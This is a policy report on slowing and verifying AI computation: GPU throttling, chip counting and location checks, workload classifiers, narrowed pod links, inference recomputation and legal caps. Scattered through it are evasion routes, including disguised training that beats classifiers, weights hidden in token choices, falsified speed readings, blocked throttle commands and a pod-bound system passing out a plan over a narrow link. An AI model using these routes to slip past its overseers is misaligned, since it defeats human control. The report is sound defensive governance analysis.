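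Each control switches on in one clock cycle, but the chip takes longer to settle at its new speed. In prefill, it took up to about 5,000 cycles with the shared-memory control, 5,000 to 7,000 with the bandwidth control and about 80,000 with the smaller cache. The cache takes longest because data already stored there stays usable until the chip replaces it. At the A100's 1,410 million cycles per second, 80,000 cycles take about 57 microseconds. The study gives about 50 milliseconds, roughly a thousand times too long. Ma and Forzani don't give a comparable figure for decode because their measure of progress during a run didn't capture the slowdown in decode well.

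Lowering the chip's clock speeds also worked, and GPUs already have circuits that do this to save power. Cutting the clock speed of the chip's internal network to an eighth reduced prefill speed by 87% and decode speed by 59%. The researchers preferred the memory controls because clock changes slow a wider range of work. In tests on six other kinds of program, from scientific computing to graphics, the memory controls slowed the programs much less than they slowed language models, except that the shared-memory control badly slowed one physics simulation. Turning off cores slowed nearly everything.

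The shared-memory control can also apply to only some cores. This could be useful when a suspicious agent shares a chip with other work, if the operator can keep the agent on particular cores.

#### From one kernel to a whole model

To estimate the effect on complete models, Ma and Forzani added up the simulated running times of the main kernels for DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x7B. The overall slowdowns followed the same pattern as the individual tests. Attention, the part of decode that relates a new token to the earlier ones, was much less sensitive to cache latency than the matrix multiplications, but it took up only a small share of the total time.

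The longest text in these decode tests was 4,096 tokens. Attention time grew in proportion to the length of the text, so attention would make up much more of the work for an agent with 100,000 tokens of history. The latency control might then slow the agent by much less than 80%. Ma and Forzani expect their general findings to apply to newer GPUs, though the exact numbers may change. The wafer-sized Cerebras chips that run OpenAI's fastest service keep their memory beside the arithmetic units, so they would probably need different controls.

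### How well throttling works as a cap

Throttling reduces a chip's performance to a fraction of normal, so the resulting speed depends on the starting speed. An 80% cut would slow Claude Opus 5 from 52 tokens per second to about 10, twice the speed at which people read. The same cut would slow a service that runs at 750 tokens per second to 150, or 28 times reading speed. Slowing that service to reading speed would require a cut of more than 99%.

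The starting speed also depends on how many users share the server. The example server from the first section could give each of a very large number of users at most 20 tokens per second, or give a single user up to 650. If an operator throttled it by 80% and then removed all but one user, that user could still get up to 130 tokens per second, more than six times the speed each user got before the throttling. This assumes that the control works as well on one stream as on the 128 tokens in the simulation, which the study did not test.

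The chip can't correct for this by itself, because it doesn't track which memory requests and calculations produce a token. Someone would have to measure how fast the model generates text and adjust the throttle until the speed reached the target. If the operator's software did the measuring, a hostile operator or AI could falsify the result.

#### Regaining the lost speed

An operator can recover speed by switching to a smaller model. If throttling slows a model from 100 tokens per second to 20, a model one fifth the size could run at roughly 100 again, because it needs about a fifth as much data for each token. Ma and Forzani think this switch reduces the risk, which is reasonable if the danger comes from the most capable models. But it doesn't help supervisors who need time to read the output, since they would again face 100 tokens per second.

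The operator may not have to give up much capability. Ma and Forzani argue that rewriting the kernels would recover little speed, because the ones they tested already adapt to the available resources. But an operator could also store the same model's weights in fewer bytes or use speculative decoding, neither of which the study tested. Both are common ways to make models run faster, so a regulator would have to assume that an operator seeking more speed would use them.

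Buying more of the slower chips restores total throughput. Five chips at 20% of normal speed do as much work as one at full speed, if the work divides easily among them. They also cost about five times as much, which might deter a small company but perhaps not a government or a large AI developer.

Extra chips do less to speed up a single stream. An operator can split a model across them so each fetches fewer weights, but the chips must then exchange results for every token. A limit on interconnect speed, like the one the United States dropped in 2023, would make splitting the model less effective. The two limits could therefore work better together than alone.

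#### Who slows the chip, and when

The study assumes that neither the AI nor a hostile person, even one with physical access to the chip, can alter its hardware. But a government that owned the chips could try to disable the controls physically, and the study doesn't estimate how hard that would be.

It also leaves open how anyone would know when to slow the chip. Ma and Forzani suggest that the chip could monitor the model's internal activity for signs of misbehaviour, or that a trusted authority outside the chip could send a cryptographically signed command. The first option would require researchers to understand models much better than they do now. In the second, checking the signature would probably take longer than switching the throttle, but both would be quick compared with the hours or days that people may need to notice a problem.

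An adversary who can't forge such a command might still block it, and the chip would keep running at full speed. A regulator could avoid this by making the slow setting the default and requiring a signed licence for full speed, though honest operators would lose speed whenever their licences arrived late. Chips already in private hands wouldn't have the controls.

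## Checking a data centre against a declared limit

Most chips in use today have no built-in limit on how much they compute, so an inspector has to use a data centre's hardware, records and traffic to work out whether it is keeping to a cap.

Suppose an operator claims that a data centre holds 12,800 chips of 10^15 FLOP/s each, that the chips run one approved model and do no training, and that no copy of the model writes faster than 10 tokens per second. An inspector can check the number of chips fairly well today and can find out with some confidence what kind of work they do, but the speed of each copy is much harder to check.

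### Counting and locating the chips

The inspector starts by counting the chips, because their number times their rated speed gives the data centre's maximum computing speed, here 1.28 × 10^19 FLOP/s. For a model that uses 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, that is at most 64 million tokens per second. The count alone would prove that the data centre complies with Aguirre's cap of 10^20 FLOP/s, whatever the chips are computing. If the limit were 10^18 FLOP/s, the inspector would need more evidence, because the chips could exceed it at any time.

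Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose that inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. They would rather track chips from the factory onwards than search for secret data centres, partly because few companies make the chips. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, adds that most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, which makes verification easier. But even a perfect count of the chips in declared data centres would not reveal chips elsewhere. Smuggled chips may leave no formal records, and governments may not let foreign inspectors into military sites.

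#### Location checks by signal delay

Between visits, inspectors could check roughly where each chip is by sending it a signal and timing the reply. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the method:

1. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends a signal to the chip.
2. The chip replies with a message signed with its own secret key, which proves which chip sent it.
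3. The server measures how long the exchange took and calculates the greatest distance the signal could have travelled.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so:

maximum distance = round-trip time in milliseconds × 100 km

If a chip answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 5 milliseconds, it must be within 500 km of it. A chip in Beijing, more than 4,000 km away, could not answer in under 40 milliseconds. An operator can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem closer.

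Real connections are slower than bare fibre because cables take indirect routes and equipment along the way adds delay. *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* gives an example in which they are six times slower. A chip with such a connection would have to be within 100 km of the server to answer within 6 milliseconds, but the reply would rule out only distances above 600 km. Inspectors would therefore need servers near every major data centre. Transformer reports that IAPS, a think tank, estimates this would take 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total.

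IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* describes timing as the most promising way to verify a chip's location. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that satellite navigation is a poor alternative because operators could fake the signals and data centre walls often block them. Researchers have demonstrated the timing method on H100s, and Nvidia has developed optional software that works in a similar way.

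The method fails if someone extracts a chip's secret key and uses it to answer from another device. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, suggest recognising each chip by its physical characteristics instead of a key. Their prototype re-identified up to 100% of chips, but only in small-scale tests. Even a secure version could only narrow a chip's location to a region, not a particular building. Inspectors could use it to detect that chips had left the country, but they would still need the count.

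### Bills, customers and electricity

The next step is to find out how much of the ceiling the operator uses. Cloud companies already record the hardware each customer rents, the hours it runs, and its power and network use, to bill customers and detect fraud. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates these records as usable for oversight today.

In a 30-day month, 12,800 chips provide about 9.2 million chip-hours. If customers' bills account for 7 million, the inspector should ask how the other 2.2 million were used. At full rated speed, those hours would be enough for 8 × 10^24 FLOP, not far below the European Union's threshold of 10^25 for training a model. Scher and Thiergart call this approach compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of what its chips did, and inspectors verify the entries. The operator then has to show that too few unexplained hours remain for a serious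 violation.

A company that runs its own chips may have no billing records. A provider that rents out chips must know who its customers are to enforce a limit on each one. Under "know your customer" rules, similar to those for banks, a cloud company would verify a customer's identity, owners and stated purpose before renting out large amounts of computing power. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for providers to add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. Like API limits, this fails if a customer divides its work among providers that don't share their totals.

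Electricity meters provide a check that doesn't depend on the operator's software. If each chip, with its share of the cooling and other equipment, draws 1.4 kilowatts at full load, the declared chips would need at most 18 megawatts. A reading of 27 megawatts would suggest more than 6,000 undeclared chips or some other large load. Infrared images taken from a distance can reveal the waste heat from undeclared buildings.

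A power meter is too crude to show what the chips are doing. Scientific simulations can use as much power as AI, and a small training run can go unnoticed in the total. Training the language model BLOOM used an average of 150 kilowatts (about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day), less than 1% of what the example building can draw.

### Classifying the work

To tell training from inference, an inspector can look at a chip's power use, temperature and memory activity. In training, the chip first runs the model forwards, as it does in inference. It then works backwards through the network to calculate how each weight should change, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward run, and finally updates the weights. These phases leave a pattern in the measurements that software can learn to recognise.

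Classifiers can identify AI training accurately when nobody is trying to hide it. Ansari cites classifiers that did so with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, using data from a cooperative computing centre. Nobody had systematically tested such classifiers against deliberate disguise when Ansari reviewed them in April 2026, but two studies have done so since.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, built a classifier to detect hidden training from nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, taken once a second. They collected 1,404 runs on nine chip models, including 421 disguised training runs. Over five rounds, they designed new disguises to beat the classifier and then retrained it to catch them, ending up with 20 families of disguise. The final classifier was 98.2% accurate overall. To test it on unfamiliar disguises, they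 left one family at a time out of its training. It still caught 15 of the 20 families at least 90% of the time, but accuracy on the hardest workloads ranged from 43% to 87%.

The classifier also mistook about 3% of other work for training. If every chip in the example building were running inference, checking each one once would produce about 390 false alarms. Repeating the check would help, unless the same non-training programs kept triggering it. The inspector could require stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but would then miss more real training.

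Rahman and Tajdari assume that the operator can't falsify the readings. That is reasonable when a cloud company is monitoring its customers, who don't control the underlying machines. When an inspector is monitoring the cloud company, which does control them, the assumption is reasonable only if the chips have protected sensors.

An inspector could bring a separate sensor instead of relying on the chip's own. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 and recorded the current ten million times a second. From five seconds of recording, their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They then tried four ways of disguising the workload. The classifier detected three of them at least 99% of the time, even when it had not seen that disguise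 before. It detected the fourth 48% to 88% of the time, but adding a rule based on the brief dip in power during a weight update raised this to at least 98%.

The disguises also reduced training speed by 28% to 69%, so an operator would need between 1.4 and 3.3 times as many chips to finish on schedule. This helps the inspector, because extra chips are easier to find than a subtle change in power. But Gargiulo and Kulp tested only one chip. An inspector would need physical access to thousands, and a way to stop the operator from tampering with the probes.

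It may also be possible to measure how busy a chip is without trusting the chip or the computer that contains it. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores timing a chip on test tasks, such as multiplying matrices or holding data in memory. The tests should take longer if hidden work is competing for the chip. The study looks at whether these signals are informative and does not offer a complete inspection method.

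Classifying workloads as training or inference matters most for rules that treat the two differently, such as the proposal that companies use 80% of their computation to serve customers. It doesn't show how fast any copy of a model is running, because fast and slow inference both count as inference.

### Narrowing the network links

Inspectors can also arrange the hardware so that some kinds of work become impractical. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of 128 chips, which they call pods. Chips within a pod would keep their fast links of around 400 gigabits per second. The link from each pod to everything else would carry only 1 megabit per second in each direction.

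This works because pods need to exchange far more data for training than for inference. When many pods train a model together, each one works out how it would adjust every weight, and the pods have to combine their results. For Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, each set of adjustments takes up about 810 gigabytes. At one training step every 6.2 seconds, a pod would have to send and receive about 131 gigabytes per second. For inference, the pod only has to exchange text, which Scher and Thiergart estimate takes at most 85 kilobytes per second, about 1.5 million times less.

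Developers can train with much less communication by compressing the adjustments and combining them less often. Scher and Thiergart allow for a 10,000-fold saving, which brings the requirement down to 13 megabytes per second. They set their limit about a hundred times lower, which is still high enough for text. The numbers are illustrative and depend on training methods that keep improving.

An inspector could check the links with cameras and occasional visits, without seeing any data or code. The pods would also need shielding against hidden radio equipment. The narrow links would hinder some ordinary work, because images and video need more capacity than text, and loading Llama into a pod would take about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest a switch that briefly opens a fast link, perhaps once every 48 hours. The fast link would need close supervision while open, because a 400-gigabit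 link can carry a full set of Llama's adjustments in 16 seconds.

#### What a narrow link can limit

A token needs very little capacity. Llama chooses each token from a list of about 128,000, and 17 bits are enough to number them all, since 2^17 is 131,072. A link that carries 1,000 tokens per second therefore needs only:

1,000 tokens per second × 17 bits = 17,000 bits per second, or 17 kilobits

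Compression could reduce this further. Even without it, the 1-megabit link could carry about 59,000 tokens per second, which matches the combined reading speed of 11,000 people. To hold a pod's output to one person's reading speed, the link would have to be limited to about 90 bits per second.

Even that would limit only what leaves the pod. For a model that uses 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, 128 chips could produce up to 640,000 tokens of reasoning per second. The system could work on a problem at that rate for an hour, then send a 500-word plan over the 90-bit link in two minutes. A narrow link can stop a system from flooding the outside world with messages, stealing large files or coordinating closely with other pods, but it can't slow the system's reasoning inside the pod.

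#### Lucid Computing's design

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes a looser version, which the company is developing. Each pod is a rack of 72 chips with a limit of 1 gigabit per second, averaged over a minute. A router sends each request to a randomly chosen pod, so pods can't easily pass work to one another in a fixed order.

| | Scher and Thiergart | Lucid Computing |
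|---|---|---|
| Chips per pod | 128 | 72 |
| Limit in each direction | 1 megabit per second | 1 gigabit per second |
| Tokens the link could carry | 59,000 per second | 59 million per second |
| Time to load a model of 1,000 gigabytes | 93 days | 2.2 hours |

Lucid Computing claims that its design would slow the training of a new model ten times larger than today's biggest by a factor of at least 350, and more likely 1,000 to 10,000. These are the vendor's own estimates, based on analysis generated by an AI research tool, and the company had not built the design or let anyone try to defeat it. It says the factor could fall to about 25 if the operator could choose which pods each router served, so it wants auditors to assign the pods at random.

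The design could help enforce a cap on speed because it would not allow pods to search the web or run commands themselves. The model would send each request to software outside the pod, which would carry it out and return the result as a new message. An inspector could then count an agent's steps at the pod's boundary, or require a delay between them, even without seeing the reasoning behind them.

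#### The dispute over reinforcement learning

Network limits were designed for training in which thousands of chips constantly combine their results. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a model attempts many tasks, software scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to do more of what worked. Making the attempts is inference, and it can take up most of the computation. Scher and Thiergart conceded in 2024 that their limits would not prevent training that consisted mainly of inference.

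Sceptics have since argued that network limits might hardly slow reinforcement learning. Suppose a developer has hidden 5% of its chips in an undeclared building. The other 95% could attempt training tasks while appearing to serve customers, and the hidden chips could train the model on the results. Most attempts teach a model little, so the developer might lose little by using only the best few per cent of them. The sceptics think that stricter measures, such as wiping the servers' memory every few minutes, could delay training by a year or more, because developers might need that long to find new methods. The sceptics would not rely on any estimate of the delay if AI systems were designing those methods.

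The sceptics' "hardly at all" and Lucid Computing's 350 times mostly refer to different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. Lucid's figure is for the initial training of a model too large to fit in one pod. The company explicitly excludes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning within a pod, although it maintains that the limits would stop such training from spreading efficiently across many pods.

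That last claim depends on how often the chips making the attempts in each pod need an updated model. The table shows how long it takes to send one. At 1 megabit per second, a developer could send a 1,000-gigabyte model to each pod only four times a year, though a 3-gigabyte model would take less than seven hours. At 1 gigabit per second, the large model could arrive several times a day. Random routing wouldn't hinder this much, because every pod would need the same update. The sceptics seem right about Lucid Computing's limit, but Scher and Thiergart's would still make it hard to train a large model this way unless the developer could send much smaller updates.

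A cap on total computation slows reinforcement learning by limiting the number of attempts a model can make at its training tasks. This works even if an inspector can't tell those attempts apart from work for customers.

### Recomputing a sample of outputs

To check whether the chips ran the approved model, the inspector can rerun some of the logged prompts on a trusted computer and compare the answers with those in the log. This is called inference verification. It also helps detect disguised reinforcement learning, because a model that is still learning gives different answers from the approved one.

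Checking an answer takes less time than writing it, because the trusted computer can process the whole text at once, as it would a prompt. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a typical speedup of three to five times.

#### Why the answers don't match exactly

Running the same model twice on the same prompt often produces different text. Chips round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order depends on how many other users the server is handling. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which a model with 235 billion parameters gave 80 different answers to one prompt over 1,000 runs, even though it was set to always choose the most likely token.

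Models usually choose among likely tokens partly at random, which makes comparison even harder. But a formula generates the randomness from a number called a seed. If the operator uses an agreed seed, the inspector can reproduce the random choices. In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, more than 98% of tokens then matched exactly.

For the rest, they measure how serious the mismatch is. The model gives every possible token a score, the seed adds a random amount to each score, and the token with the highest total wins. The inspector calculates:

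gap = highest total − total for the token in the log

The gap is zero when the tokens match and usually tiny when they differ because of rounding. It tends to be larger if the operator used a different model or changed its settings. The inspector averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the average from machines known to be running the declared model and settings.

With 300 tokens, this method could almost perfectly distinguish the declared model from a copy whose weights had been compressed to four bits each. This matters for a speed limit because the compressed copy can run faster. The method had more trouble detecting small changes in settings when the operator and the inspector used different types of chip, because honest results then varied more.

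When 98% of tokens match, rounding errors scatter the mismatches thinly across many answers. An answer from another model would contain far more of them, so an operator couldn't use the remaining 2% to slip in two such answers out of every hundred. But an operator could hide a little information in the choice of individual tokens. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, studied this as a way to steal a model's weights. For a model with 30 billion parameters, their checks left less than 0.5% of the traffic usable for hidden data, so a theft would take at least 200 times as long.

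#### How many outputs to check

The inspector doesn't have to recompute everything. If a fraction p of the outputs break the rule and the inspector picks n at random, then:

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose 1% of the outputs break the rule. Each check has a 99% chance of missing, so the chance that 300 checks all miss is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The inspector therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one violation, whether the log contains a hundred thousand outputs or a hundred billion. If violations are rarer, the same chance of detection requires roughly 3 ÷ p checks, where p is the fraction of outputs that break the rule. For one violation in 10,000 outputs, that is about 30,000 checks.

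These figures assume that a check always detects a violation. If it does so only half the time, the inspector needs 600 checks instead of 300. An honest operator may also fail some checks. If 1% of its outputs fail, 300 checks will produce about three failures, and the inspector will need a longer test to show that these are false alarms.

The most important assumption is that the log is complete, because sampling can't find an output that was never logged. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a schematic design for a gateway that captures all traffic in and out of a cluster, giving inspectors their own record. Inspectors can also measure how many chip-hours it takes to produce a sample of the logged outputs, then estimate the total for the whole log. If the estimate is only 4 million chip-hours but customers were billed for 7 million, something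 is missing from the log.

The operator must also be unable to rewrite the log after learning which parts the inspector will check. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) uses hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters the record. If the operator hands over the hashes before learning which records will be sampled, it cannot change those records without the inspector noticing. The inspector then recomputes the sampled parts, allowing for small numerical differences.

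#### How ready the methods are

Karvonen and colleagues have published software that works with vLLM, a widely used program for running models, so companies could start spot checks on open-weight models now. But published tests still fall far short of inspecting a hostile operator's largest model. The biggest model that Rinberg and colleagues tested has 30 billion parameters, about a fiftieth the size of DeepSeek's flagship.

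If the model is secret, the inspector also needs a trusted place to run it, because the operator won't want to hand over the weights and the inspector won't trust a computer that the operator controls. Rinberg and colleagues propose a separate verification server, isolated from the machines that serve customers, where security can take priority over speed. Scher and Thiergart think it would be hard to create a data centre that rival countries would both trust.

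Mathematical proofs could in principle show that an operator ran the right model without revealing its weights, but they are still far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that proving one 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 23 days of preparation and 18 days to generate the proof.

### Checking the speed of one copy

The inspector now has a good idea of how much the building computed and which model it ran. Neither shows whether each copy kept to 10 tokens per second. Consider two ways to use the same model:

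- A million copies each write 5 tokens per second.
- Ten thousand copies each write 500 tokens per second.

Both produce 5 million tokens per second and use 10^18 FLOP/s, about 8% of the building's ceiling. The number of chips and the total billed to customers are also the same. Power use would differ somewhat, because smaller batches require more memory traffic per token. But the inspector would need to know the batch sizes and the software in detail to interpret the difference, and other work in the building could easily obscure it.

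Recomputation doesn't help either, because it can show which tokens a model wrote but not whether writing them took a second or a minute. Inspectors could pose as customers, but they could time only the release of the text, not its generation, and they wouldn't see the operator's internal agents.

To close this gap, inspectors would need attested, time-stamped logs that record which conversation each token belonged to and when the model generated it. A protected device would sign each entry as it was made and include a hash of the previous one, so that nobody could add, remove or rearrange entries later. The device would need its own clock, since an operator who controlled the clock could make a fast copy look slow.

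The closest existing design is the guarantee processor proposed by Petrie and colleagues. They suggest that these processors could combine detailed records from many chips into a simple claim, such as that a model's training used less than a certain amount of computation, without revealing the exact figure. A similar claim about speed could be that no conversation in the data centre exceeded 10 tokens per second that day. To support it, the processors would have to track conversations that moved between chips and recognise when several conversations were one agent's work.

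An inspector's own probe might provide a rougher check sooner. A model reads its weights once per decode step, perhaps 20 to 750 times a second, and a probe like Gargiulo and Kulp's samples the current fast enough to pick up a rhythm like that. If the steps were visible, their rate would give an upper bound on how fast any copy of the model on the chip could be writing, unless it used speculative decoding, which can produce several tokens per step. Gargiulo and Kulp tested only whether they could recognise the type of work, so someone would still have to test whether a probe can measure its pace on a busy server.

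If inspectors can't get evidence they trust, Barnett proposes as a last resort that a state switch off or disconnect its chips and let inspectors from rival countries confirm it. An operator could do this with part of a building. Switching off nine chips in ten would cut the maximum total computation to a tenth, and an inspector could verify that by walking through the aisles. However, the remaining chips could still run a copy of the model at full speed.

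## Putting a cap into law and enforcing it

A provider can raise its own rate limits, a chip designer can leave out the meter, and a data centre operator can turn inspectors away. Only a law can stop them, but the main government rules on large AI models concern how companies train them.

### What existing rules cover

The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk, which gives its developer extra duties. A 2023 US executive order required companies to report models above 10^26 FLOP, but it is no longer in force. Britain's code of practice for frontier AI uses comparable but looser benchmarks and has no statutory force. None of the three imposes a duty on inference. However, Ansari's comparison covers too few places to rule out a limit elsewhere, such as in a US state.

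Under the European threshold, a company could train a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and run a million copies at 750 tokens per second without triggering the extra duties. Training with 2 × 10^25 FLOP would trigger them, but the threshold still wouldn't limit how fast the model ran.

The EU Act applies to AI systems that companies use internally, with narrow exceptions, according to an analysis by Pistillo that Ansari cites. This matters because customer rate limits don't cover a provider's own agents. But nobody has worked out in much detail what the Act's duties would mean for a model while it runs.

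One American rule already restricts who can use large amounts of computing power. According to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, since 19 November 2026 companies have needed a licence to ship certain chips to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to firms based in China and some other countries. A data centre may also need a licence to serve a Chinese firm on that scale with chips it already has. The rule depends on where the customer is based, so it doesn't slow customers in the rest of the world.

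### What a legislator has to decide

#### Whom to bind

A legislator could put the duty to enforce a cap on the developer, the cloud provider or the chip maker. Developers often serve their own models, so they can pace the output and count the tokens. But a law that binds only developers would not cover a company that runs somebody else's published model.

Cloud providers could fill some of that gap. Heim and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, argue that these companies could secure hardware, keep records, verify what customers do and enforce rules. This oversight is easier for training, where a few identifiable customers rent large clusters for long periods, than for inference, where software sends huge numbers of small requests. Monitoring inference also reveals much more about how individuals use AI than monitoring training does.

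There are few chip makers, so regulators could watch them closely. But chip makers don't know which model a buyer will run, and they can build circuits that enforce a cap only into chips they haven't made yet. Aguirre thinks software and firmware updates could implement many requirements on existing chips, although lasting solutions would need new hardware.

#### How large an operator must be

Most proposals exempt small operators, which makes sense for a limit on total computation but not for a limit on speed. For example, Aguirre would require stricter hardware checks for clusters capable of 10^18 FLOP/s. A cluster of 900 chips at 10^15 FLOP/s each would fall below that threshold. Running a model that uses 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, it could in theory produce 4.5 million tokens per second, enough for 6,000 copies at 750 tokens per second each.

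A law that limited the speed of each copy would therefore need a different exemption. It might exempt weaker models, regardless of cluster size, or systems that can't act without a person's approval.

#### What to report

Monthly totals are enough to check a limit on volume. For a speed limit, the operator would have to report the fastest rate that any copy reached over a short period, because monthly totals don't show short bursts of activity.

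#### How to punish violations

A fine deters a company only if it costs more, on average, than the company gains by breaking the rule. Suppose a company earns an extra $10 million for every day it exceeds the cap, and inspectors detect one such day in ten. The fine would have to be more than $100 million for each day they detect.

Aguirre would rely partly on lawsuits. In Keep the Future Human, he proposes strict liability for AI that is highly general, capable and autonomous, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. They could recover full damages from any responsible party. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. Developers of smaller systems could avoid strict liability by supplying credible estimates of their training computation and maximum inference rate.

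Fines and lawsuits come after the harm, so a law meant to give people time in a crisis would also need to specify which official can order an immediate slowdown and how long it can last.

#### How to change the number

The economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) argue in *Technology Speed Limits* that limits on risky technologies in general should change as evidence arrives. People learn about a risky technology partly by using it on a larger scale and partly by waiting, since some harms take time to appear. Expanding too fast may cause irreversible harm, while waiting delays the benefits. In their mathematical model, a regulator gets the best guaranteed result by capping how much the technology can expand in each period and basing each new cap on what people have learned.

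Their speed limit applies to the growth of a technology, not to the running speed of an AI system, and they don't calculate a number for either. But the argument supports giving a regulator the power to revise a cap without waiting for a new law. The legislature could still set the range of permitted caps and require the regulator to publish its reasons for each change.

### Aguirre's steps from a pause to an international limit

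Keep the Future Human includes an example of how governments could introduce Aguirre's limits of 10^27 FLOP in total and 10^20 FLOP/s:

1. The US government asks companies to stop new training runs that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. The request covers every company that is based in the United States, does business there or uses chips manufactured there. The government urges other countries to do the same and warns that it may lift the pause if they refuse.
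2. Within about a year, companies must register training runs above 10^25 FLOP with a US agency. Whoever holds the chips reports the total computation they perform. Any tightly connected cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP/s needs regular permission from a remote "governor", which receives data from the hardware and requests for more computation.
3. The United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips negotiate an agreement and create an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Members impose equally strict rules on their own chip makers and restrict exports of high-end chips to countries that stay out.
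4. The chips report their computation directly to the international agency. It agrees on limits with the member countries, which give them legal force, and it can change the limits later.

The opening request could go out quickly because it needs no new hardware, but it covers only training. Under these steps, the rate limit has no legal force until the international agency and its members agree on it. Before then, the remote governor could slow a large cluster by approving less computation, but the example includes no rule for when it should.

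A request covering chips manufactured in the United States would reach fewer foreign companies than one covering American-designed chips, because TSMC makes most advanced chips in Taiwan.

Aguirre's plan depends heavily on the move from American rules to international ones. The threat to lift the pause gives other governments a reason to cooperate, but it also means one uncooperative government could end the pause for everyone.

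### Caps and taxes on research computation

Some newer proposals would slow the development of AI instead of its use. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof proposes limiting the computation that companies use for their own research. By one estimate, based on one company in one year, the final training run accounts for only about 10% of that computation. The rest goes to experiments, failed runs and making training data, so a limit on training runs alone would not affect most research.

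The proposal would set a hard cap on each company's research computation for the year. Below the cap, companies would pay a tax that rose with use, starting at a level of use high enough to exempt small companies. A separate limit on each training run would stop a company from using its whole allowance on one model.

For example, the law could exempt a company's first 10^26 FLOP of research each year from the tax, then tax the next 4 × 10^26 at 20% of their cost and the next 5 × 10^26 at 100%, and forbid anything above 10^27. A company that reached the cap would pay 58% more for its computation overall, and twice the normal price for the last half of it.

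The cap is for dangers that may appear suddenly above some level of capability, while the tax is for problems that grow gradually. The tax would slow companies less as AI became more valuable and they became willing to pay more, but this also reduces what supporters and critics of a slowdown call an overhang. If companies can't train larger models while chips and algorithms keep improving, they may advance suddenly when the restriction ends. For this reason, felipecalerof prefers slowly rising limits over a six-month pause.

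These measures limit how much computation a company can use for one purpose in a year. They don't limit how fast its models run, and it could use its whole allowance in January.

The main objection is that a company could record research as serving customers. According to the proposal, an auditor can check for this by subtracting the computation used for customers from the company's total, because AI companies already track their computation carefully. But this works only if the company reports its customer computation honestly. Suppose a company reports using 20% of its chips for research and disguises another 5% as serving customers. It would do a quarter more research than it reported, and the subtraction would not reveal it. The limit on individual training runs would help, because a huge run is harder to disguise than thousands of experiments. The law would also have to count related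 companies together, or a developer could get two allowances by splitting itself in two.

#### Token taxes

A token tax charges for each token a model produces. If a provider sells output at $50 per million tokens, a 20% tax raises the price to $60. Total volume falls if customers respond by using less. But the tax on each token is the same however fast the model writes, so it doesn't limit speed.

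In felipecalerof's view, a flat token tax is a poor response to catastrophic risks, because those risks come mainly from how capable a model is, not how widely people use it. To slow job losses, felipecalerof would instead tax more capable models at higher rates, if evidence showed that those models were the ones replacing workers. Governments would then need a good way to measure capability. They also couldn't set the tax very high, because businesses would switch to running open-weight models on their own machines. felipecalerof acknowledges both problems and is more tentative about this tax than about the limits on research.

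### The AI Futures Project's options for pacing US developers

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offers four ways for the US government to slow the development of the most capable models. It recommends starting with whatever is simplest to enforce and moving to better rules as auditors gain experience.

| Option | Example | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies may use their computation only to serve outside customers | Training and research |
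| Required shares of computation | At least 70% for outside customers and 25% for published safety research | Share left for making models more capable |
| Older models only | Companies may use AI for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier | Capability of the models that help with research |
| Maximum risk | Less than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month | Whatever independent assessors judge dangerous |

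None of these options directly limits how fast a model runs. Required shares could even increase how much work AI does for customers. Suppose a company has a million chips and uses 400,000 for customers and 600,000 for research. To comply with the 70% rule, it would have to use at least 700,000 for customers, an increase of 75%. Only 50,000 would be left for making models more capable. If the company later tripled its chips, that remainder would grow to 150,000.

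#### How auditors would check

The AI Futures Project wants auditors to have as much access to the companies as employees do. Companies would have to stop buying AI-generated data from outsiders and stop training on their customers' data. Otherwise, an outside firm could rent a model as a customer, use it to make training data and sell the data back.

Safety research is harder to check, because much of it also helps make models more capable. The proposal would require companies to publish the code and results, with limited exceptions, instead of asking auditors to separate the two. A company that used its safety allowance to improve its models would then be paying for work that also benefited its competitors. The group would start with a requirement of about 5% and raise it only if the arrangement worked.

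To enforce the nine-month rule, auditors would also have to recognise when a model is helping with AI research. One advantage of the rule is that the public would probably get to use a new model before the company used it to build the next one. The rule would also slow research most if AI were improving very quickly, because a nine-month-old model would then be far behind.

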